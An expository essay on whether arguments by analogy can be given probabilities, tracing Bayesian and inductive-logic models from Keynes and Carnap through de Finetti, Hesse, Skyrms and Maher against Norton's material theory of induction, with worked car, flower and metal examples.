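# Can an analogy be given a probability? Bayesian models of analogy and Norton's incompleteness argument

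## The question and the tools needed to follow it

In an argument by analogy, we infer that one thing has a feature because something similar has it. Suppose someone is considering a used car. Her neighbour owns the same model, from the same year and with similar mileage, and it has run for five years without a major repair. She concludes that the car for sale will probably be as reliable. When a friend asks how probable, she says "about 70 per cent". It is hard to say what would justify 70 per cent rather than 55 or 90, or any number at all.

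Philosophers have worked on this problem since at least 1921, when the economist John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability*. Bayesian philosophers have built probability models in which the similarity of two cases raises the probability of a conclusion by a definite amount. John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, argues that the numbers in these models come from facts or opinions about the world that the models do not supply. Both sides use a few terms and one theorem, and the car example can explain most of them.

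### Similarities and differences

The neighbour's car is the source of the analogy, the known case from which the argument starts. The car for sale is the target, the less known case about which the argument draws a conclusion. The source is usually the more familiar case, as when an electric circuit is compared to a plumbing system and the plumbing is the source (Gentner and Smith, 2012, *Analogical Reasoning*). Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* gives the example of pharmacologists testing a drug on mice to find out whether it will work in people, where the mice are the source and the people are the target.

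Keynes called the known similarities between source and target the positive analogy, and the known differences the negative analogy. The two cars' shared model, year and mileage belong to the positive analogy. If the neighbour keeps her car in a garage and the car for sale has stood by the sea for two winters, this difference belongs to the negative analogy. There is also much the buyer does not know, such as whether the last owner towed a caravan.

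The obvious way to turn all this into a probability is to count shared properties, but the result depends on how the properties are listed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), John Stuart Mill proposed in 1843 that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, the probability is 0.9 that they will agree in a further one. By that rule the buyer needs seven agreements out of ten. If she replaces "same model" with "same engine, same gearbox, same brakes", her seven out of ten become nine out of twelve, and the probability rises to 75 per cent although she has learnt nothing. The seller has good reason to list more similarities than she would. Mill added the condition that we must know both things well, and so rejected Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets may carry life because they too circle the sun and turn on an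 axis, but this condition does not settle how to count properties.

Counting also ignores relevance. It gives colour as much weight as mileage, though only mileage has something to do with breakdowns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an extreme example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as the relation "is congruent with" among line segments, but the fact that swans of the same colour gather in groups is no reason to infer that congruent segments do. The encyclopedia concludes that nobody has ever formulated an acceptable general rule for analogical inference.

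The problem does not arise when all the relevant factors are known. If year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history together fix what a used car is worth to a given buyer, then two cars that match on all six are worth the same to her, and she can deduce one car's value from the other's. She has no such list for breakdowns. If she had one, and the cars matched on every item, the probability would be 100 per cent, so 70 per cent would still be wrong, but for a different reason.

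### Bayes's theorem

Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of confidence and ask how evidence should change it. For this they need conditional probability. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability that both are true divided by the probability that B is true.

Let H be the claim that the car for sale will run for five years without a major repair, and E the evidence that the neighbour's car did so. The buyer's prior probability for H is the probability she gives it before she takes E into account. Say it is 0.5. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence on the supposition that the claim is true. She reasons that if the car for sale is going to last, the model is probably a sturdy one, and so the neighbour's car would probably have lasted too; she puts P(E | H) at 0.7. If the car for sale is going to fail, she puts the probability that the neighbour's car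 would still have lasted at 0.3. Bayes's theorem combines these figures into the posterior probability, the probability of H once she has taken E into account:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not-}H)\,P(\text{not-}H)} = \frac{0.7 \times 0.5}{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = 0.7$$

The denominator is the overall probability of the evidence, which Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, calls its "expectedness". The calculation is easier to follow with a hundred buyers in the same position. Fifty of them are looking at cars that will last, and 35 of these buyers have a neighbour whose car lasted. The other fifty are looking at cars that will fail, and 15 of them have such a neighbour. So fifty buyers have a neighbour whose car lasted, and 35 of them are looking at a car that will last.

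Bayes' theorem thus gives the buyer a probability of 70 per cent. The difference between the two likelihoods, 0.7 and 0.3, represents how similar she thinks the cars are. If she thought they were unrelated, the likelihoods would be equal and her probability would stay at 0.5. If she thought they were nearly identical, she might choose 0.95 and 0.05, and her probability would rise to 95 per cent. The prior matters as much. If she started with a prior of 0.2, because a mechanic had told her that few cars of this age last, the original likelihoods would raise her probability only to about 37 per cent. The theorem determines how to combine the three inputs but not what values they should have.

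Most arguments by analogy draw on facts that the reasoner already has, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The buyer, for example, has probably known about her neighbour's car for years. A fact already in the background cannot raise a probability a second time, so some Bayesians, including the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon, have instead used analogy to help set the prior.

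### Predicting the next case from past ones

Much of the work on analogy concerns series of observations rather than single claims. A predictive probability is the probability that the next observation has a given outcome, given the observations so far. An example is the probability that a coin lands heads on the next toss after three heads in five tosses. To calculate this, it helps to know whether the order of the tosses matters. Someone who judges the tosses to be exchangeable thinks that their order does not matter, so heads-heads-tails is as probable as heads-tails-heads or tails-heads-heads. In general, a series is exchangeable if reordering its outcomes never changes its probability (Huttegger 2016, *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*).

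Exchangeable tosses need not be independent. If we draw a coin at random from a bag in which half the coins land heads 80 per cent of the time and the other half 20 per cent, the probability of heads on the first toss is 0.5. After one head it rises to 0.68, because the coin is now more likely to be the kind that favours heads. After two heads and a tail, in any order, it is again 0.68. Past tosses therefore change the probability of the next one, but only through the number of heads and tails. A judgement that tosses are exchangeable can be mistaken, for example if somebody swaps the coin halfway through, because the order of the results then matters.

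If the buyer judged the two cars exchangeable, she would be treating them like two tosses of the same coin. That would make the connection between them too strong, since one of them has been kept by the sea, but treating them as unrelated would make it too weak. Most arguments by analogy fall between these extremes. An observation of one thing should affect predictions about another, but less than an observation of the other thing itself would, and the probability models have to specify how much less.

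A more familiar way to estimate a probability is to look up how often similar things have happened. A reference class is the set of past cases whose frequency one uses to estimate the probability of a new case. Suppose 60 per cent of all cars of this age go five years without a major repair, as do 75 per cent of this model and 50 per cent of those kept near the coast. The car for sale belongs to all three classes, and the records don't show which figure the buyer should use. She can narrow the class to cars of the same model, year and mileage that have been kept near the coast, but she may then find only four. If she uses the neighbour's car alone, the class has one member and the frequency of success is 100 per cent.

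Putting a case in a reference class already requires judging it similar in the ways that matter, so using a frequency does not avoid the problem of analogy. Keynes thought there was no direct and simple way to get from an observed frequency to a numerical probability because, as Pietsch explains, past cases differ in their circumstances and so rarely deserve equal weight. The problem is greatest when few past cases closely resemble the new one, as when some researchers use historical precedents to estimate the probabilities of AI outcomes.

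### What the two sides claim

Bayesians who work on analogy hold that a modeller can build similarity into the probabilities, for example as a difference between two likelihoods, as in the car example, or as a rule by which tosses of one coin count in part towards predictions about another. The degree of support can then be calculated, and anyone who dislikes the answer can trace it back to an assumption and dispute that. For most of its history, this approach has been more an aim than an established method. Pietsch quotes the philosopher Patrick Maher, who observed in 2001 that there was no accepted probability model of inference by analogy, although nearly everyone accepts such inferences and many think that probability can represent inductive reasoning in general.

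Norton replies that a model yields a number only after someone has put facts or judgements into it. On his material theory of induction, background facts, rather than universal rules, make an inductive inference good. Suppose that the gearbox is nearly always the part that fails in this model of car, and that both cars have gearboxes from the same production run. Those facts would support the inference from one car to the other, and a buyer who wanted to know how strong the inference was should look at service records. In *Analogy*, a chapter of the same book, Norton recommends this kind of inquiry rather than a search for better formal principles for weighing similarities against differences. He also has a general argument, a proof in *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference* (2019) that no nontrivial calculus of induction can be complete.

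Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, quotes Norton as accepting that the facts in many domains do authorise some form of Bayesian analysis. (Paul Bartha, whose own theory of analogy Norton criticises, also wrote the encyclopedia entry cited above.) A Bayesian, in turn, can admit that 0.7 and 0.3 came from what the buyer knows about cars. Asking whether "70 per cent" is a good answer can mean asking whether it is consistent with the buyer's other probabilities, whether her evidence supports it, or whether it is useful to her. The dispute is easier to follow if we keep these three questions separate.

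The buyer's probabilities are inconsistent if she gives 0.7 to the car's lasting and 0.4 to its failing, because they add up to more than 1. A bookmaker can exploit her by selling her two tickets, one for 70 pence that pays £1 if the car lasts and one for 40 pence that pays £1 if it fails. She pays £1.10 and collects £1 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Bas van Fraassen used a Dutch book to argue against any rule that raises a probability without new evidence. His argument applies to a buyer who moves from 50 to 70 per cent, by rule, merely because she has thought about her neighbour's car again. Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who developed the theory of exchangeability, also asked little more than consistency of a rational person. As Huttegger describes his view, exchangeability is a personal judgement that already presupposes knowledge of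 the situation, and a person's predictions have to agree with the judgements she has made.

Support is harder to establish than consistency. A buyer with likelihoods of 0.7 and 0.3 and a buyer with likelihoods of 0.95 and 0.05 can look at the same two cars and arrive at 70 and 95 per cent. Both can be consistent, but they cannot both be right about what the evidence warrants. Earlier Bayesians, from Laplace to the early Rudolf Carnap, hoped to settle such disagreements with symmetry principles that every rational person would have to adopt in the right circumstances. Subjective Bayesians gave up that hope and let people choose their own priors. Norton objects in the chapter *No Place to Stand* that their probabilities then stop measuring support and become "an amalgam of opinion and evidential warrant". Most of his case against probability models of analogy concerns support, so a proof that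 a model is consistent does not answer it.

A poorly supported number can still be useful, but scientists can also use an analogy without assigning it a number. Bartha holds that the practical purpose of analogies in science is to help people decide which conjectures are worth exploring. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a synthetic compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into the same S shape that morphine did. He conjectured that it might also kill pain. The analogy gave him enough reason to test the conjecture, and tests on animals and eventually on people confirmed it.

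The buyer's position is different if the seller offers her a five-year warranty for £400 and a major repair would cost £1,500. If she cares only about the average cost, she should take the warranty whenever the probability that the car lasts is below about 73 per cent. An estimate of "between 50 and 70" is therefore precise enough for this decision. But at 75 per cent she should turn the warranty down, so a buyer who hesitates between 70 and 75 has to ask what supports one figure over the other, apart from her own choice of likelihoods.

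## From Keynes to Carnap: why the first inductive logics could not register similarity, 1921 to 1963

Keynes thought that logic settles how strongly the car buyer's evidence supports her conclusion, much as it settles whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Peden (2021), in *Probability and arguments*, credits him with the first clear and systematic defence of this view, which philosophers call the logical interpretation of probability. In the 1940s Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical empiricist, developed the idea into a calculus with exact numbers, but those numbers did not depend on how alike two things were.

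### How Keynes got a probability from an analogy

In *A Treatise on Probability* Keynes asked how past cases support a generalisation, such as "all cars of this model last five years". Suppose a buyer knows of four cars that lasted, but all four were kept in garages and driven only on Sundays. She can't tell whether the model or the gentle use explains the record. A fifth car that lasted despite working as a taxi would help her more than another three Sunday cars. Keynes held that new instances strengthen an argument only because they may remove unessential resemblances, such as being kept in a garage, so a hundred instances known to be exactly alike would support the generalisation no more than one.

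For Keynes, the probability of a generalisation also depends on its content. Hume expected eggs that look alike to taste alike. If he had also expected them to be equally nourishing, he would have claimed more on the same evidence, and Keynes would have given the claim a lower probability. Adding a condition raises the probability, so "all cars of this model with a full service history last five years" is more likely to be true than the same claim about every car of the model.

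Keynes then worked out how instances add up. Let p₀ be the prior probability of the generalisation, and let qₙ be the probability that all n cars would have lasted even if the generalisation were false. After n cars that lasted, the probability of the generalisation is

$$p_n = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + q_n\,(1 - p_0)}$$

This is Bayes's theorem with a likelihood of 1 for the evidence if the generalisation is true, since every car the buyer checks must then have lasted. If her prior is 1 per cent, thirty Sunday cars, each with a 99 per cent chance of lasting even if the generalisation is false, raise her probability to only 1.3 per cent. Thirty cars with a more mixed history, each with an 80 per cent chance, raise it to 89 per cent. Ten taxis with a 50 per cent chance each raise it to 91 per cent.

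If p₀ is zero, the result is zero after any number of cars. Keynes showed that the probability of a generalisation approaches certainty as instances accumulate, provided that its prior is above zero and that each further success would remain uncertain by at least some fixed amount if the generalisation were false. He complained that earlier writers had assumed a prior without justifying it. The economist William Stanley Jevons, for example, had treated any unexamined hypothesis as equally likely to be true or false.

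Keynes thought that in most ordinary cases the prior comes from analogy, so he still had to explain why two features found together should have any chance of being connected. He answered with the principle of limited independent variety. An object has countless apparent properties, but he supposed that they all arise from a finite number of "generator" properties. The design of a car's gearbox, for example, might be responsible for the car's sound, its fuel consumption and its tendency to fail in the fourth year. Properties that arise from the same generators form a group and always occur together. If the number of groups is finite, two of an object's properties picked at random have a nonzero chance of belonging to the same one. With ten equally likely groups the chance would be one in ten, and with a million it would be one in a million, which is still enough for the formula to work.

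A feature may have several possible sources, a complication Keynes called a plurality of generators. A car, for example, may last because it is well built or because nobody drives it. Such a feature is a poor guide to what else will accompany it. To support a strictly universal generalisation, Keynes needed the further assumption that there is some chance of a feature having only one source, and he admitted that he did not know what could establish it. He suggested that perhaps we should conclude only that any given car of the model will probably last, not that all of them will.

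Limited independent variety is an assumption about the world. Keynes described a universe in which it would fail, where very small differences of shape or size brought bodies under quite different laws. Nature could still be uniform there, because identical causes would always have identical effects, but no two situations would be identical, so nobody could predict anything. Keynes needed only a prior probability above zero for limited variety in our universe, which the regularity we have met so far could then raise without circularity. Experience cannot supply that initial probability in the same way. Keynes suggested only that, for some kinds of object, the mind may be able to grasp directly that the principle holds. He did not claim that it was self-evident in the way a logical axiom is, and he refused to excuse it on the ground that "the assumption is after all a very little one".

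This is hard to reconcile with his claim, earlier in *A Treatise on Probability*, that the validity of induction is "a question of logic and not of experience". He meant that evidence supports a conclusion to the same degree whether or not the conclusion turns out true. He illustrated this with two lists from Jevons. The numbers 5, 15, 35, 45, 65 and 95 all end in five and are divisible by five, and 7, 17, 37, 47, 67 and 97 all end in seven and are prime. The first pattern holds for every number ending in five, but the second fails for 27. Keynes held that if the two sets of instances resemble each other equally, the two arguments are equally good. That may be so, but by his own account neither argument has any force without a prior above zero. For numbers too, he traced that prior to an assumption about how many independent laws govern them.

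Keynes also didn't expect the theory to yield figures like 70 per cent. He thought an induction has a numerical probability only when we can make definite assumptions about the number of independent and equally probable influences at work. Otherwise we can't put a number on an argument's strength, though we can say that one argument is stronger than another, and sometimes that it is very strong.

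### The Johnson-Carnap rule

W. E. Johnson, a logician at Cambridge, and later Carnap got exact numbers by asking how probable the next outcome is, given a tally of past ones. In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), Carnap defined the kind of probability he wanted as "a certain logical relation between two sentences". Johnson's work was published only after his death and had gaps, which the mathematician Sandy Zabell later filled, as Huttegger recounts.

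Suppose a botanist finds an unfamiliar plant whose flowers are red, orange or blue, and records the colour of each flower she sees. She makes three assumptions. She judges the observations exchangeable, so their order doesn't affect their probability. She gives every possible sequence of colours a probability above zero. And she accepts the sufficientness postulate, which says that the probability that the next flower has a given colour depends only on how many flowers of that colour she has seen and how many flowers she has seen altogether. This probability is written fᵢ(nᵢ, n) for colour i, where nᵢ is the number of flowers of that colour among the first n.

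Compare two records of ten flowers. One has four red, three orange and three blue; the other has five red, two orange and three blue. Blue has the same count and the same total in both, so by the sufficientness postulate its probability is the same. The three probabilities add up to 1, so whatever red gains from its fifth flower, orange must lose by having two instead of three. Comparing other pairs of records in this way shows that, for a fixed total n, each additional flower adds the same amount to the probability of its own colour, whichever colour it is and however many flowers of that colour there already are. The predictive probability is therefore a straight line in the count:

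$$f_i(n_i, n) = A_i(n) + B(n)\, n_i$$

(With only two colours there is no third to hold fixed, and the straight line has to come in as a separate assumption.) If B were zero, past flowers would make no difference and the botanist would never learn anything. Otherwise we can divide by it. Writing aᵢ for Aᵢ/B and using again the fact that the probabilities add up to 1, we get

$$f_i(n_i, n) = \frac{n_i + a_i}{n + \sum_j a_j}$$

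So far the a's might change as the record grows. Exchangeability rules this out. It requires that red followed by orange be as probable as orange followed by red, whatever the botanist has seen already. Let a′ stand for the values after one more flower. The denominators on the two sides are the same, so they cancel, and what remains is

$$(n_{red} + a_{red})(n_{orange} + a'_{orange}) = (n_{orange} + a_{orange})(n_{red} + a'_{red})$$

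This has to hold for every tally. Put both counts at zero, with all the flowers so far blue, and then put one red and no orange. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves a′ for orange equal to a for orange. The same argument works for the other colours, so the a's are constants, and the result is the Johnson-Carnap rule:

$$P(\text{next is } i \mid \text{record}) = \frac{n_i + a_i}{n + \sum_j a_j}$$

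The a's act as counts of imaginary flowers that the botanist adds to the ones she observes. In his 1950 system Carnap set every a to 1. Two years later he let their common value vary, and in his final system he let them differ from one another. Pietsch rewrites the rule as a weighted average of the observed frequency and the prior probability. If λ is the sum of the a's, the frequency has weight n/(n + λ) after n flowers, and the prior has the remaining weight. With three colours and every a equal to 1, the frequency has a weight of 10/13 after ten flowers. With every a equal to 10, its weight is only 1/4, so the botanist learns more slowly when the a's are large.

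Now suppose the first ten flowers are all orange. With every a equal to 1, the probability that the next is red falls from 1/3 to (0 + 1)/(10 + 3), or 1/13. If the first ten are all blue, it also falls to 1/13. Orange resembles red more than blue does, and a botanist might well think that a species with orange flowers is more likely to have red ones too than a species with blue flowers is, but the rule does not take this similarity into account.

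Changing the a's does not help. If she gives red an a of 3 because red is common among related species, its probability is 3/15 after either ten oranges or ten blues. This follows directly from the sufficientness postulate, under which red's probability depends only on the number of reds and the total number of observations, which are zero and ten in both cases. The postulate that produces the formula therefore also excludes any influence of similarity.

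Keynes and Carnap therefore treat a repeated observation differently. Under the Johnson-Carnap rule with positive a's, every further orange flower raises the probability of orange, even if it is known to match the last one in every respect. Pietsch points out that for Keynes, an instance identical to an earlier one in all relevant circumstances adds no support.

### De Finetti's theorem and two views of symmetry

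Bruno de Finetti reached the same rule from another direction. His representation theorem says that every infinite exchangeable series of tosses has the same structure as tosses of a coin drawn from the earlier bag of biased coins. If someone judges such a series exchangeable, her probabilities are exactly those of a person who thinks that the coin has some fixed but unknown bias, that the tosses are independent once the bias is given, and that the possible biases have certain prior probabilities. In symbols, for a particular sequence of n tosses with h heads,

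$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int_0^1 p^h (1-p)^{n-h}\, d\mu(p)$$

Here p is a possible bias towards heads, and μ is the prior over these biases. The integral averages the probability of the sequence over all the biases. For the bag, μ puts half its weight on 0.8 and half on 0.2. Heads-heads-tails then has probability ½ × 0.8² × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.08, as does any other order of two heads and a tail.

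Exchangeability does not determine μ, and the choice of μ can change the answer a good deal. Suppose two people judge the same tosses exchangeable and see two heads and a tail. The one who imagines the bag gives heads a probability of 0.68 on the next toss, while the one who thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely gives it 0.6.

The theorem extends to more than two outcomes, with μ as a prior over the proportions of red, orange and blue. The Dirichlet distributions are a convenient family of such priors, with one adjustable number for each outcome. Huttegger notes that choosing a prior from this family gives the Johnson-Carnap rule, and the adjustable numbers are the a's. So the sufficientness postulate in effect restricts μ. A botanist who expects species with many orange flowers to also have many red ones can keep exchangeability and choose a μ outside the Dirichlet family, for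 example a mixture of several Dirichlet distributions.

Whether she is entitled to do so depends on what one thinks a symmetry assumption is. The early Carnap thought that anyone with no evidence about the order of the outcomes was rationally required to treat them as exchangeable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* adds that his measures of confirmation belong to a framework that a scientist accepts before looking at the evidence, and do not represent anybody's personal opinions. She gets her degrees of belief by updating the framework's measure on everything she has observed.

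De Finetti, by contrast, thought that judging a series exchangeable already takes some knowledge of it. Suppose the botanist's assistant picked the flowers while walking from a wet valley up to a dry ridge. Soil may affect colour, so a run of blues at the end might mean something different from a run of blues at the start. To call the observations exchangeable is to judge that there is no such effect, and on de Finetti's view a person who knew nothing about how the flowers were collected would be in a poor position to judge that. He asked only for consistency, so the botanist can reject both the Johnson-Carnap rule and exchangeability, but she can't consistently use the rule while denying that the observations are exchangeable.

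For the early Carnap, letting orange count in favour of red requires a new principle that every rational person must accept. De Finetti's view allows a botanist who believes that red and orange pigments have a common chemical origin to choose assumptions to match. De Finetti himself studied series that are exchangeable only within a type, such as tosses of two similar coins. But a colleague who thinks the pigments are unrelated can choose other assumptions and be just as consistent, so de Finetti's approach does not provide what Keynes wanted, a single degree of support that the evidence gives to the conclusion.

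### The metals objection

Carnap had claimed that his measures of confirmation took account of the variety of the evidence and of analogies between cases. Achinstein (1963), in *Variety and Analogy in Confirmation Theory*, proved that no measure satisfying Carnap's own requirements could do either. Appealing to the "logical width" of a predicate, roughly the range of variation it covers, did not help.

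His example concerned the metal rhodium. Suppose chemists want to know whether rhodium has a newly discovered property H. They might learn that platinum, a very similar metal, has H, that oxygen, which is quite dissimilar, has it, or that some other dissimilar substance lacks it. The first finding should support the conclusion that rhodium has H most, and the last should support it least. Achinstein had shown that all three give rhodium the same probability of having H. In 1964 the Cambridge philosopher Mary Hesse showed in *Analogy and Confirmation Theory* that this is also the probability it had before there was any evidence.

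A small example with two known properties, being a metal and melting above 1,900 degrees Celsius, shows how this happens. Rhodium has both properties, platinum has only the first, and oxygen has neither. The two properties and H allow eight combinations, which Carnap's system treats as the outcomes, just as the botanist's rule treated the three colours. If each combination has an a of 0.5, then λ is 4, and the probability that rhodium has H is 0.5 before any evidence.

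If the chemists learn only that some other substance has H, Hesse's formulas give a probability of 0.60 that rhodium has it too. The probability rises to 0.67 if they learn that the substance is also a metal, and to 0.75 if it also melts above 1,900 degrees. Carnap had this kind of inference in mind when he discussed analogy in 1950, with known similarities and no known differences. But platinum melts at a lower temperature than rhodium. Observing that platinum has H adds 1 only to the weight of the combination "metal, lower melting point, H". Rhodium must belong to either "metal, high melting point, H" or "metal, high melting point, not H", and both still have a weight of 0.5, so the probability that it has H drops back to 0.50. Agreement on a hundred further properties would not change this, because one known difference is enough to put the two metals in different combinations.

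Hesse saw that the trouble was general, because any two things we meet in practice differ in some way that we know of. The botanist's orange flowers grew in different places and had different heights, and if she records these differences, the system no longer lets her learn from one plant about the next. To get the results that made Carnap's system attractive, she has to leave the differences out, which breaks his rule that we should use all our evidence. Hesse added that we can't treat the resulting probabilities as approximations that a finer description would correct, since a finer description would return them all to their starting values.

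Hesse considered the reply that we may ignore causally irrelevant differences. The botanist might say that height has nothing to do with colour. But to know this, the botanist must already have accepted a causal law, based on earlier cases that also differed in ways she ignored. Arguing that ignoring such differences has usually worked raises the same difficulty, since the past successes were not identical cases either. Hesse concluded that a theory of confirmation has to justify analogy itself. Someone less hopeful about such theories could take this as a reason to think that judgements of relevance must come from outside them.

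Carnap answered Achinstein in the same issue of the journal, in *Variety, analogy, and periodicity in inductive logic*. He had already outlined a revised system in a 1959 book with the philosopher Wolfgang Stegmüller. The old axioms required every complete combination of properties to be treated alike, and Hesse identified this symmetry as the source of the failure. The new axioms required equal treatment only among the properties within a family, such as the colours, and among families of the same size.

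Within these looser limits Carnap suggested averaging two calculations. One treats the properties as separate, so that what we learn about H in one substance bears on H in others but has no connection with melting points. The other treats each complete combination as its own outcome, as the old system did. If m(e) is the probability of some description e before any evidence, the average is

$$m(e) = \eta\, m_{separate}(e) + (1 - \eta)\, m_{combined}(e)$$

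where η lies between 0 and 1. Hesse extended this formula to three families of properties and proved that it does what Achinstein's example requires. With λ at 4 and η at one half, the probabilities that rhodium has H come out as follows.

| What we know of the source | Separate properties only | Combinations only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with rhodium on both properties, has H | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
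| Platinum: agrees on one, has H | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Oxygen: agrees on neither, has H | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Agrees on neither, lacks H | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Only the average of the two calculations distinguishes platinum from oxygen, because the known similarities and differences change the weight each calculation gets. The pattern of similarities and differences between rhodium and platinum has a probability of 0.030 on the calculation that treats the properties as separate and 0.025 on the other, so the weight on the first rises from 0.50 to about 0.55. For rhodium and oxygen the probabilities are 0.020 and 0.025, so that weight falls to 0.44. The more a substance agrees with rhodium, the more weight goes to the first calculation, on which finding H in that substance makes it more probable that rhodium has H.

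The gap between 0.55 and 0.54 is small, and the figures depend on η. When η is 0.1, the platinum evidence gives rhodium a probability of 0.51, and when η is 0.9, it gives 0.59. The formula also does not depend on which property the two metals share. If platinum had matched rhodium's melting point but had not been a metal, the result would still have been 0.55, though a chemist would probably think that resemblance much weaker. Hesse conceded that Carnap's introduction of the formula looked "somewhat arbitrary", but argued that an analysis of analogy could yield the same postulates with few arbitrary assumptions. She had similarly objected that Keynes's generators were cumbersome and devised for the purpose.

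Carnap returned to similarity in work published after his death, this time using distances between properties. Orange lies close to red in the space of colours, so a high frequency of orange could raise the probability of red. He thought the effect was usually very small, and negligible after many observations. According to Pietsch, critics objected that such distances are rarely available, and that even colours can be arranged in many different spaces, which would put orange at different distances from red. Stegmüller, who had worked closely with Carnap, suggested in 1973 that Carnap was really talking about subjective probability.

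## Writing similarity into the prior, 1938 to 2013

Later authors changed the Johnson-Carnap rule so that an orange flower could count in favour of red. Some dropped the sufficientness postulate but kept exchangeability, and in their models the influence of similarity fades as observations accumulate. Others dropped exchangeability too, so that every orange flower added directly to the weight of red. The influence of similarity can then last, but if it does, the predictions may never converge to the observed frequencies.

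### Mixing Carnapian rules

In 1993 the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed averaging several Johnson-Carnap rules with different a's. Suppose the botanist thinks her plant makes one of two kinds of pigment. If it makes the first kind, red and orange flowers are common and blue ones rare, and she would use a = (4, 4, 1) for red, orange and blue. If it makes the second, most flowers are blue, and she would use a = (1, 1, 7). She gives each hypothesis a probability of one half. The probability that the first flower is red is then the average of 4/9 and 1/9, or 0.278.

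Now she sees an orange flower. Orange had a probability of 4/9 on the first hypothesis and 1/9 on the second, so by Bayes's theorem the first hypothesis rises to 4/5. She also adds the flower to the count within each rule, which puts red at 4/10 on the first hypothesis and 1/10 on the second:

$$P(\text{red} \mid \text{orange}) = \tfrac{4}{5} \times \tfrac{4}{10} + \tfrac{1}{5} \times \tfrac{1}{10} = 0.34$$

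If the flower had been blue, the first hypothesis would have fallen to 1/8:

$$P(\text{red} \mid \text{blue}) = \tfrac{1}{8} \times \tfrac{4}{10} + \tfrac{7}{8} \times \tfrac{1}{10} = 0.1375$$

Under each rule, the orange flower makes red slightly less probable. Red's overall probability rises only because the orange flower makes the first hypothesis more probable. Red has a probability of 0.21 after ten orange flowers and 0.05 after ten blue ones, whereas the single rule with every a equal to 1 gave 1/13 in both cases.

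The mixture is still exchangeable. Blue followed by red has a probability of 0.444 × 0.1375 ≈ 0.061, and red followed by blue has a probability of 0.278 × 0.22 ≈ 0.061.

Exchangeability also explains why the effect, which Huttegger calls transient, fades with more observations. Suppose half the flowers so far are red. After ten flowers, the probability that the next is red is 0.47 if the other five are orange and 0.33 if they are blue. After a hundred flowers, the corresponding probabilities are 0.495 and 0.468. By de Finetti's theorem, an orange flower can affect the botanist's prediction of red only by changing her opinion about the species' fixed but unknown proportion of reds. After a hundred flowers, she knows that proportion fairly well from the number of reds.

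### The wheel of fortune

Skyrms's own example was a wheel of fortune that can stop at north, east, south or west. If it stops at north, it may be biased that way, and a bias towards north should favour east and west over south. He mixed four rules, one for a bias in each direction. Hill's (2013) figures for this mixture, in *Reasoning by Analogy in Inductive Logic*, correspond to a rule for northward bias with an a of 5 for north, 2 for east and west, and 1 for south. Each direction starts with a probability of 0.25. After one stop at north, the probability of north rises to 0.40, east and west each fall to 0.22, and south falls to 0.16. East and west are then more probable than south, but less probable than they were before the stop.

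Carnap had proposed a principle of analogy that such a model should satisfy. If red is more similar to orange than to blue, then seeing an orange flower must make red at least as probable as seeing a blue one would, whatever else has been observed. Skyrms's mixture satisfies this principle after one spin, but Festa (1997) proved in *Analogy and Exchangeability in Predictive Inferences* that the mixture can violate it after more spins.

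His counterexample starts with ten spins, five landing on south and five on west. A southward and a westward bias are then equally probable, and the other two biases are very improbable. If the eleventh spin lands on east, that should leave north more probable than if it lands on south. But east is twice as probable on a southward bias as on a westward one, while south is only ten-sevenths as probable. East is therefore stronger evidence of a southward bias, the bias that makes north least probable. North has a probability of 0.065 after the east and 0.068 after the south.

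Festa also found mixtures that avoid the problem. With three outcomes like the colours, a mixture avoids it if every rule that favours red more than another rule does also favours orange at least as much as that other rule, and blue no more. The botanist's mixture meets this condition, so observing an orange flower always leaves red more probable than observing a blue one would. But Festa pointed out that the method does not extend to the wheel. East and west would both have to rise with north, but because they are opposites, each would also have to fall when the other rises.

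In *Predictive Probability and Analogy by Similarity in Inductive Logic* (1995), Di Maio replaced the sufficientness postulate with a weaker condition that Carnap had suggested. Suppose a record of flowers includes ten that are either red or orange, and the rest of the record is fixed. The probability that the next flower is red must then be a linear function of how many of the ten are red. Di Maio derived all the rules that satisfy this condition, and some of them are sensitive to similarity. Hill objects that linearity seems somewhat arbitrary, and Carnap himself did not think it the most plausible candidate for an axiom.

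### Two properties at once

The metals example involved combinations of properties, and two yes-or-no properties produce the same pattern as the wheel. A black swan differs from a white swan or a black cat in one respect, and from a white cat in two. Hill and Paris showed in *An Analogy Principle in Inductive Logic* (2013) that, with two properties, the probability functions that satisfy their analogy principle correspond to solutions of Skyrms's wheel.

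One simple solution is to keep a separate tally for each property and multiply the results. A white swan then counts towards "swan" and so towards "black swan", while a white cat counts towards neither property. This satisfies Carnap's principle, but it ignores which properties occur together. Suppose one person has seen five black swans and five white cats, and another has seen five black cats and five white swans. Each has counted five black animals and five swans out of ten, so with equal a's both assign a probability of 0.25 to the next animal being a black swan. The first person should surely be more confident. According to Hill, every probability function has this fault if it satisfies a strict form of Carnap's principle for all evidence that the language can express without generalisations.

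Patrick Maher accepted a weaker analogy effect to avoid this. In *Probabilities for two properties* (2000), he asked which degrees of certainty are rational for a person with no background evidence. His model is a version of the average between separate properties and whole combinations that Carnap had suggested in reply to Achinstein. Maher interprets the weight η as the probability that the two properties are statistically independent, in which case learning an animal's colour would not change the probability that it belongs to a given species.

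The average does give the two observers different probabilities. If every a is 1 for the separate properties and 0.5 for the combinations, and η is one half, the first observer gives a black swan a probability of 0.46 and the second gives it 0.04. But ten such animals also reduce the probability of independence to less than 1 per cent, so the calculation through which a white swan supports a black one has little weight in the average. Maher noted that his model does not satisfy Carnap's principle in general.

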